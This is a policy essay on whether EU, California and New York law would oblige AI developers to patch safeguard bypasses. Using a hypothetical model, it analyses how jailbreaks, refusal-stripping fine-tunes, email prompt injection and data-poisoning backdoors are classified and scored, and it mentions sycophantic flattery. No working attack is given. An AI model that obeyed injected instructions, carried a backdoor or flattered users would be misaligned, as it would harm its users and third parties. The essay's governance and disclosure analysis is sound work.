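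If weights are software and also count as their own source code, the open-source exemption frees a company that releases a model under a permissive licence from the manufacturer's duties, but not one that gives away a similar model under a restrictive licence. This could be a strange outcome, because the restrictions may be there to prevent misuse.

Osier's company earns money from the API but gives the weights away, which makes it harder to decide whether the weights count as commercial. The Commission's draft treats a free "community" version and a paid version as different products, even if their code is almost identical, and only the paid version makes the publisher a manufacturer. But the draft also treats a free, open-source VPN app (a program that routes a user's internet traffic through other servers) as commercial if it lets users pay for additional servers. The weights alone offer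 users nothing to buy, so they resemble the community version. The VPN example would fit better if the company put the small Osier in a free app with a button for buying access to a larger served model.

How a model's development was funded doesn't affect whether its release is commercial. A model that cost investors a billion euros to train can still be a non-commercial release if its publisher doesn't monetise it. Not-for-profit organisations may even earn money from their software without making the release commercial, as long as everything left after costs goes to not-for-profit objectives.

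Products placed on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the patching duties unless somebody substantially modifies them, which helps the developers of existing models. The Commission treats every copy of downloadable software as placed on the market on the day the maker first offers that version. R1 and gpt-oss-120b both appeared in 2025, so the exemption covers even a copy downloaded in 2030. A thermostat made in 2030 to a 2025 design is not exempt, because each physical device has its own date.

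### Stewards, hosting sites and people who build on the weights

A company that does not have the manufacturer's duties may still be an open-source software steward. The CRA uses this term for an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. In an example from the draft guidance that is close to Osier, a company writes a component for its own products, also publishes it free of charge, and keeps maintaining it, which makes the company the steward of the published version.

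Article 24 requires a steward to adopt a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and to cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on what it does for the project. A foundation that only manages a project's brand and collects donations does not have to report anything. A steward that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents that affect them. One that also supplies engineers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities it learns of and, where appropriate, inform users. Osier's company would be in this last group.

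A steward is exempt from the CRA's fines and has no duty to write a patch. OpenSSF's *Stewards playbook* explains that, in return, a steward may not put the CE marking on the software it supports. The marking shows that a product meets EU requirements.

Even these duties apply only to those who provide sustained support. A company that uploads a model's weights and never works on them again may not count as a steward, so a developer can have fewer duties if it abandons a model sooner. A private individual who publishes open-source software without monetising it has no such duties. That would include a hobbyist who removes Osier's refusals by fine-tuning and posts the result under an open-source licence, assuming Osier's own licence allows it.

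The site that stores the hobbyist's file normally has no duties either. Under the CRA's preamble, hosting software on an open repository does not in itself make it available on the market. The site becomes a distributor, which must check certain things about the products it passes on, only if it supplies the software commercially. The preamble also lists hosting among the kinds of support that stewards provide, which creates some tension, but a steward must play a main role in keeping particular software viable, and a site with a million models does not do that for each of them. In the draft's own example of a package repository, a public store of program components, neither the repository nor the individual developer has any duties.

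The duty then passes to whoever turns the weights into a commercial product. Suppose a small legal software firm downloads Osier, fine-tunes it on contracts and sells it in a program that law offices install. Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the final guidance, someone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. The firm would therefore have to handle vulnerabilities in the whole program, including any that come from Osier, even though it could not have trained the model itself.

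The CRA also requires the firm to exercise due diligence before it uses Osier. The preamble suggests checking a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running extra tests. These checks suit a shared library, which may have years of patches to review, better than a model, whose developer may have released a newer model instead of patches.

CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of a substantial modification, which would make the fine-tuner a manufacturer. That may be too broad. Under the CRA, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose, and training a general legal assistant on more contracts may do neither. The duties also apply only to someone who makes the modified product available on the market, so a person who removes a safeguard for private use takes on none.

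### A boundary drawn for ordinary software

For most software, it makes sense for patching duties to focus on copies that users hold. Someone with a vulnerable program on their own computer depends on the maker for a patch. A company that runs the program itself can fix it without anyone's cooperation and, as *Patching the Cloud* observed, has more reason to do so.

The CRA covers AI safeguards that are hard to repair more readily than those that are easy to repair. The developer of a served model can change its weights or classifiers for every user at once, but the CRA covers that model only if an installed product needs it. When the CRA covers a copy that a user holds, the manufacturer may have to produce a technically difficult repair that the user can refuse. Phones are the main exception, because the maker controls the updater and the owner rarely has a reason to resist. If users download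 only the weights, the CRA may impose no duty to repair them.

This section covers who has these duties and for which products. A duty to repair safeguards would also require a safeguard bypass to count as a vulnerability.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

Some duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) apply to the model itself, however the developer supplies it. The heaviest apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

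Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

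If a new jailbreak let ordinary users obtain expert help with a biological weapon, Osier's provider would have to reduce the risk, not just report it. The AI Act does not specifically require it to close the jailbreak. The provider could retrain the model, add a classifier or restrict access, and it might argue that other safeguards already kept the risk acceptable. If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns after evaluating a model, it can require further mitigation or order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

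A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter must assess risks throughout a model's life and continue monitoring after release. They must update their risk report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they must add safeguards or limit the model's availability. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Act requires "without undue delay". These deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

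| Serious incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days of its resolution. Apart from security breaches, the deadlines concern harm that has already happened, so a jailbreak that circulates online but has led to no known harm will not normally trigger a report. Under the CRA, by contrast, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability once an attacker has exploited it, even if nobody can yet show any damage.

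The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of a large open model therefore has the same duty to mitigate risks as the provider of a hosted one.

That duty is harder to fulfill after a developer publishes a model's weights. De Gregorio argued that the monitoring and weight-security measures in the Code's third draft do not address the risks once the weights are public. The final Code reflects part of this argument. It ends the duty to protect weights from theft when the provider makes them publicly downloadable. It also directs providers to make safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking their release plans into account. Providers must therefore do most of the useful work before release. The Code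 still lists recall as a possible response, but a provider cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

People who modify a model rarely become responsible for it under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such threshold, so it could bind a fine-tuner whom those rules do not cover, provided the fine-tuner sells the result.

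### High-risk systems

Article 12 of the CRA applies to products that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as a program that uses Osier to rank job applicants and that employers install on their own computers. If the manufacturer meets the CRA's security requirements, including those on handling vulnerabilities, and shows this in its declaration of conformity, the law presumes that the program also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

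The CRA deals directly with attacks on models in only one place. Its preamble says manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model produce errors. Hiding text in a CV to make a hiring model rank it first would be a clear example of an adversarial attack.

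The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities, and the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to plan an attack.

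An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 12 will have little effect until those duties apply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

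SB 53 does not require a developer to repair a safeguard. Its closest requirement is that the developer follow its published framework. If Osier's company promises in its framework to fix serious jailbreaks within a week and then fails to, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it promises only to "review" them, the state has much less to enforce. A company therefore faces more liability when its commitments are specific than when they are vague.

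New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. According to Davis Polk, large developers must publish and follow frameworks under the final version too.

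New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in how quickly developers must disclose an incident, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours, against California's 15 days. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the report must give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items concerns a remedy, whereas the final report under the CRA must describe the security update or other corrective measure. IRMI adds that New York's attorney general can enforce the act but that injured people cannot sue under it.

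| Rules | Main duties in force | Is a fix required? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, in the form of mitigating systemic risks; no duty to close each bypass |
| AI Act and CRA Article 12, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for systems with listed uses |
| SB 53, California | Since January 2026 | No, unless the developer's own framework promises one |
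| RAISE Act, New York | From January 2027 | No, unless the developer's own framework promises one |

The thresholds leave out some widely used open models. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights active at each step times the number of training tokens (small pieces of text). DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, gives 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. By that estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1's additional training probably did not close the gap. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its developer has no duty under these rules to mitigate the risks or report an incident. If the CRA also does not cover the developer, because of its definition of software or its open-source exemption, the only party with a duty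 to repair the model may be a company that has built it into its own product.

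## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model

The European Union's act defines three terms, each narrower than the last, and attaches a different duty to each. A vulnerability is "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A cyber threat, a term from an earlier EU law, is anything that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, in proportion to the risk. An exploitable vulnerability has "the potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions", and a manufacturer must not release a product that it knows contains one. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it on a system "without permission of the system owner". Of the three, only actively exploited vulnerabilities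 have a 24-hour reporting deadline.

The wording about permission is fairly easy to apply to thermostats. A burglar who exploits the flaw in the Brae has no permission, while an owner who opens up her own Brae to run different software needs no one else's permission. But suppose someone downloads Osier's weights and fine-tunes the copy until it refuses nothing. The person who removed the safeguards is also the system owner, so nobody has acted without permission. Under the CRA, Osier's company therefore has no actively exploited vulnerability to report, however dangerous the altered copy may be.

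The answer may differ when the model runs on the company's own computers. A desktop app user who tricks the hosted Osier into giving dangerous help is using the company's system against its terms of use. That satisfies the permission test but may not be enough. The act's preamble describes active exploitation as a security breach affecting the manufacturer's users or anyone else. This includes harm to third parties but still requires a breach, and the act ties a product's security to the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data or functions. An answer about weapons exposes nobody's data and leaves the service running. A lawyer could argue that refusing is one of Osier's functions and that the user has damaged that function's integrity, but no court has yet ruled on this argument.

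### When the holder is the victim, and when the holder is the adversary

A patching duty works best when the flaw would hurt the person who has to install the patch. WinRAR's users could have lost their own data, so they had good reason to want version 7.13. Many AI safeguards instead protect other people from whoever holds the model. Osier's refusal to help design a nerve agent, for example, protects strangers. A holder who wants that help could get it through a flaw in the refusal, and would lose it by installing the patch.

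Ordinary products have a few restraints of this sort, such as the speed limiter on a lorry. Phones are a closer precedent. People used "jailbreaking" to mean removing a phone maker's restrictions from their own devices before anyone applied the word to language models.

Holders also differ in whether they want a repair. A school that runs Osier on its own computers for its pupils wants the refusals to work and will welcome a better version, but someone who downloaded the identical file to get dangerous help will not. A pupil who gets past the refusals acts without permission from the school, which owns the system, so the CRA's permission test can also produce different results for identical copies.

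### Five hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to five cases, assuming that each concerns a product the CRA covers.

| Case | Who is mainly harmed | Does the holder want a fix? | Vulnerability under the CRA? | Can it count as actively exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email hijack an assistant | The holder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bypass yields help with a weapon | Third parties | Not if the holder is asking for the help | Doubtful | Perhaps on a served model, but not on the asker's own copy |
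| An owner removes safeguards by fine-tuning | Third parties | No | Doubtful | No |
| Someone plants a backdoor through the training data | The holder, and sometimes others | Yes | Yes | Yes, once an attacker uses it |
| A model flatters its users | The holder | Often not | No | No |

The hijacked email assistant is the easiest case. A stranger sends a message containing text meant for the model, and the assistant obeys it, for example by forwarding private files. This is called prompt injection, and it breaches the confidentiality of the holder's data just as an attack on a conventional flaw would. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, but it puts jailbreaks under the same heading. This grouping makes technical sense because both work through text that the model reads, but it is unhelpful for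 a patching duty because it combines attacks on the holder with attacks by the holder.

When a bypass gets a model to help with weapons, it is unclear whether the resulting harm is the kind the CRA covers. The definition of a cyber threat includes harm to "other persons", which favours calling the bypass a vulnerability. But the manufacturer must remedy vulnerabilities in relation to the cybersecurity risk, and the CRA measures that risk by the loss or disruption that a security incident could cause. Even if the bypass counts as a vulnerability, the manufacturer could argue that the cybersecurity risk is close to nil, because an attack that someone later plans with the model's help is a different kind of harm.

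Fine-tuning raises a more basic doubt about whether removable safeguards are a vulnerability, because the ability to train a model further is also a feature that lets the legal software firm adapt Osier to contracts. An open-source licence must allow users to modify the software, so a company that publishes weights under one has already given users permission to make changes that remove the safeguards. The AI Act's Code of Practice directs providers to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning, but it treats easy removal as a risk to reduce before release, not as a flaw to patch afterwards.

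A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. The CRA's preamble lists data poisoning, one way to plant a backdoor, among "AI specific vulnerabilities". The preamble refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how an AI system behaves, which fits a backdoor and the hijacked assistant better than a paying customer seeking forbidden answers. The company might have to report a planted backdoor before anyone uses it, because the act's severe incidents include attacks on a manufacturer's development process that increase the risk to users. A break-in that altered Osier's training data would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether the duty applies if the attacker posted the poisoned text on a public website and the company later collected it along with millions of other pages. In either case the company can report only what it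 discovers, and a backdoor may go undetected in every test.

A model can flatter users excessively without an attacker exploiting it. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because of this fault, which some users may have liked. A person who suffers medically recognised psychological harm from this might have a claim under the EU's product liability directive, but the CRA's duty to remedy vulnerabilities would not apply. A duty modelled on the CRA's would therefore not cover some harms that a developer knows how to fix.

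AI companies define vulnerabilities in a broadly similar way. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined which flaws 264 companies accept reports about. Only 48 of them mentioned AI flaws at all. Of those, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (stealing a model by questioning it), 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

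The companies seem readiest to accept flaws that let someone attack them or their customers. Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, also hurt customers, but they involve no attacker and were in scope in only 17% of cases. Some companies also exclude jailbreaks for a practical reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report, but dispute, Google's view that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. The policies are a poor match for the AI incidents that Piao and colleagues compared them with, most of which concerned harmful content.

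### Why flaws in models are hard to pin down

An advisory about a software flaw normally lists the faulty component, the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. All three are hard to provide for an AI model.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in trained models are often harder to identify precisely because no line of code contains them, although they can still be easy to exploit. Osier's engineers may all agree that the model sometimes gives dangerous help but be unable to identify the weights responsible.

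AI models also lack a full specification, a document that states everything the model should and should not do. WinRAR's flaw broke an obvious rule, but developers cannot list in advance every request a chatbot will receive, and the same request may come from an attacker or a defender.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried to specify in unusual detail which cybersecurity requests should be blocked. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It blocks much routine work by professional security testers because it cannot yet reliably tell who is asking. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding a software flaw only if other widely available models could not easily find it. The requests that should be blocked can therefore change when a competitor releases a better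 model, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get no further than this margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. A minor jailbreak gets past the safeguard but yields nothing Anthropic considers dangerous. It is debatable whether that should count as a vulnerability or as a way around a false alarm.

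In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they begin. They recommend scoring the request separately from the answer, since the two scores together show how serious a finding is. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. By that standard, a patch that makes Osier refuse more often can remove one flaw and introduce another.

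Safeguards also fail only some of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for attempts to get help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 95% for Gemini 4 Neon (1 − 0.943⁵⁰) and about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra (1 − 0.986⁵⁰).

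Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors accounts may close an attacker's account long before the fiftieth attempt. Even so, a developer that cut its failure rate from 5.7% to 1.4%, though a large improvement, could not honestly say it had removed the flaw. A law would have to set an acceptable failure rate and the number of attempts over which it is measured.

Finally, a bypass may work on models from several companies. CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988, published a note about two bypasses. One affected eight assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven. Most of these assistants run on separately built models, so there is no common component to replace, as there was for the programs that shared WinRAR's code. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure,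 therefore treats universal jailbreaks as problems for companies to coordinate on rather than as one vendor's bug.

Musser and colleagues point out that an attack may work on some versions of a model but fail on others, for instance when an organisation has fine-tuned separate copies for many devices. For the same reason, a repair to one copy may not work on the others. If a developer continually retrains a model, a flaw may disappear before anyone has finished describing it.

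### The case for calling them vulnerabilities

Security specialists already have a definition of vulnerability that does not depend on code. Musser and colleagues use the one in CERT's guide to coordinated disclosure, which defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems can cause vulnerabilities. A jailbreak fits this definition if the developer's policy forbids the result. Musser and colleagues do not regard flaws in modern AI as different in kind from other vulnerabilities, and they note that people have been tricking automated spam filters for decades.

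Software can also fail unpredictably. Attackers can exploit some flaws only when two operations happen to coincide, so they may have to try thousands of times. Whole classes of software flaw have proved impossible to eliminate, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreaks with these persistent flaws. It also reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The article concludes that companies should find, score and prioritise jailbreaks as they do software flaws.

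Public bodies have started to treat safeguard bypasses like software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's note handled the two bypasses much like any other flaw that affects several vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have compared programmes that reward people for finding bypasses to software vulnerability disclosure.

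These arguments justify using the word "vulnerability" for AI models. People can record a weakness and work on it even if it has no specific location in code, its outcome is uncertain, or no fix is perfect. But a definition based on policy gives the developer considerable control over what counts. Under such a definition, a company that forbids little has few vulnerabilities, and a model published with no refusals has nothing to bypass. A legal duty would need to specify what safeguards must prevent, independently of the developer's policy. It would also need a test of misuse that doesn't depend on the system owner's permission, because in the worst cases the owner is the one misusing the model.

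### Scoring how serious a flaw is

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, scores software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, one part of the formula measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw, based on how close the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, and whether it requires an account or a mistake by the user. Another part measures the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The attacker in the Brae example gains complete control without an account or a mistake by the user, but has to send the malicious message over the home network. The flaw therefore scores 8.8, which CVSS labels "high". If the message could come from anywhere on the internet, the score would be 9.8, or "critical".

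The formula is of little use for scoring a bypass that gets a model to help with weapons. It gives a 0 to any flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easy the flaw is to exploit and however many people could die as a result.

CVSS has weaknesses in its own field too. Resilient Cyber complains that it measures severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. According to the article, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal agencies' patching deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method that considers these circumstances.

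Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework at the start of July 2026, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS is a scale that rates jailbreaks on four axes, and it covers only those that unlock help with cyberattacks.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond the tools already available |
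| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the developer cannot mitigate the jailbreak soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

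Suppose someone posts a prompt on a public forum that makes the served Osier do expert-level work on many kinds of cyberattack at the first try. The prompt would score at or near the top of every axis and be rated CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives a similar example the same rating and rates a textbook SQL injection example CJS-0. Suppose instead that a specialist spent months finding the technique, that it helps with only one type of attack and needs many retries, and that she has told only the company. The capability gain may be just as high, but the other three scores fall. They fall partly because she kept the technique private, so a bypass can receive a lower rating because its finder behaved responsibly.

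The most important difference from CVSS is that CJS compares a model's help with what attackers can already get. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used software library. Its CVSS score is still 10, the maximum. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but one that leads a model to it today is CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

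This is a sensible way to decide what to work on first, but as the basis for a legal duty, it would make each developer's own failures count as less severe the more harmful help other models give. Oathout and colleagues gave a range of models 1,849 prompts designed to test for cyber misuse. Among the models with downloadable weights, the leading one gave a violating answer in 44% of cases, while no closed frontier model reached 16% and the two best stayed below 1%. If a downloadable model already gives a certain kind of help, a bypass that gets the same help from Osier may score zero. Every developer could then cite the model with the weakest safeguards on the market as a reason not to repair its own.

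Researchers have proposed other scales. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US government agencies assess jailbreaks along four axes. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting help is. The fourth axis, depth, has no direct counterpart in CJS and measures whether the bypass works for a single reply, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. The CNAS scale also covers chemical and biological weapons.

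Resilient Cyber argues that the danger of a jailbreak depends on how the model is used, as well as on the technique and the model itself. The same jailbreak does much more damage if the model controls a company's production systems than if it answers customers' questions. A developer scoring a bypass for Osier may not know everywhere its customers have connected the model.

### Developers grading themselves

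Most developers decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by criteria they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that one company may put a finding in its top category while another barely cares about it. They add that companies have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to own the scale. Its author has an interest in that outcome as a founding member of OWASP's project to score AI vulnerabilities.

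Assessments of a bypass's severity can differ widely, as they did in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic classed the bypass that preceded the model's suspension as minor, partly because its tests showed that less capable models could produce the same results. US officials took it seriously enough to restrict access. According to CNAS, the severity was still disputed two weeks later, and the two sides had no agreed scale for settling it.

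The CJS framework addresses part of the objection. Anyone can read its criteria, and a company may not lower the calculated level. But the company still chooses the scores used in the calculation, and the capability gain score can end the process at zero. Outsiders can often check a CVSS score because a published advisory contains most of the facts behind it, but they usually cannot check a jailbreak's score because the developer has good reason to keep the technique secret.

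Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework but want more than a published rubric. They propose that researchers be able to appeal to an independent expert, that the company's leadership approve any decision to overrule the expert, and that the company publish how often this happens. A company that regularly downgraded findings would then risk its reputation.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared scale would make ratings from different companies easier to compare, although it would still rate the models of the companies behind it.

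Outside testing offers a partial check. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Such figures also help interpret the CRA's phrase "practical operational conditions", since almost any adversary can spend $300. But the test measures how well a model's safeguards hold up overall, so it does not settle how serious a particular reported bypass is.

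Ordinary patching law also relies on self-assessment. The Brae's maker judges for itself how serious a flaw is and how quickly to act, but it must document its assessment of the risks, and the authorities can demand the documents, disagree with the assessment and fine the maker. No authority enforces the CJS framework. Unless another law applies, a developer that rates a serious bypass CJS-1 risks little more than embarrassment, and only if someone outside the company learns enough to challenge the rating.

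## How flaws are reported before they are made public

A software maker that plays down a flaw usually has to defend that judgement eventually, because whoever found it will publish it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure governs the period before publication. The CRA requires manufacturers to have a policy for this, but the practice is decades older and is based mostly on custom.

### From report to advisory

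The researcher who found that an attacker can take over the Brae thermostat with a malformed message would send its maker the affected version, the steps to reproduce the attack and a description of what an attacker gains. The maker confirms receipt and begins triage, checking whether the flaw is real and new and deciding how urgent it is. Its engineers then write and test a patch. Both sides agree to keep the flaw secret until the patch is out, a delay called an embargo. Afterwards the maker publishes an advisory, and the researcher can publish her own account. The maker or a coordinator can reserve a CVE number during the embargo so that both documents include it.

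Two international standards describe how software makers handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal steps in between, from verifying the report to releasing the fix. Neither sets a deadline for the patch. For organisations starting from nothing, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers a shorter guide, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, with a sample policy to copy.

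The process becomes harder when many makers share a flaw. The library in the Brae might also run in door locks and boilers from forty other companies. The researcher cannot know them all, and if one of them publishes early, the others' customers are exposed. A coordinator can handle this for the researcher. The best-known one is CERT/CC, which the US Defense Department's research agency founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm had disabled thousands of computers. CERT/CC looks for the affected vendors, passes the report on and tries to get them to agree on one publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that under this arrangement no single vendor owns a flaw or can suppress it indefinitely. If a vendor does not answer, CERT/CC can publish anyway, by default 45 days after the first report.

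### Why a deadline moves the vendor

While a flaw is secret, a vendor has little reason to pay for a patch, since most of the harm falls on others. A publication date gives the vendor a reason, because customers will then know that it had months to act, and attackers will have the details. The deadline works only if vendors believe it will be enforced, so Google's Project Zero team has rarely made exceptions to its 90-day limit. Willis (2020), writing for the team, said its primary goal over the previous five years had been faster patch development.

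A publication deadline puts users at risk because, if the vendor misses it, they face a published flaw with no patch. Google (2015) answered that attackers spend far more on finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often already know about a flaw in a high-profile product when a defender finds it. In those cases, Google argued, secrecy mostly keeps the victims uninformed. This argument was hard to test at the time, since nobody can count the flaws that attackers keep to themselves, but it has grown stronger as AI has made flaws easier to find.

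From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If a vendor met that deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47, for example, was published on day 77. A vendor that missed the deadline lost the extra 30 days, unless it asked for a grace period and could finish the patch within another two weeks. For flaws that attackers were already using, the limit was seven days instead of 90.

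### How AI strained the deadlines in 2026

An embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In a hypothetical case where attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw independently, they have about a 14% chance of finding it during a three-month embargo (1 − 0.95³). If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to about 66%.

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. According to kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers find the same flaws with AI at about the same time, often on the same day. Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that the private list for security reports had become almost unmanageable because so many people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. The project now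 tells people to treat a flaw found with AI as already public and to send it straight to the maintainers concerned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, observed that maintainers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree.

Secrecy also makes the best fix less likely, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, because a small closed group can miss legitimate uses of the code and has less capacity for testing. That drawback is worth accepting when a flaw is really secret, but not when several other people already know about it.

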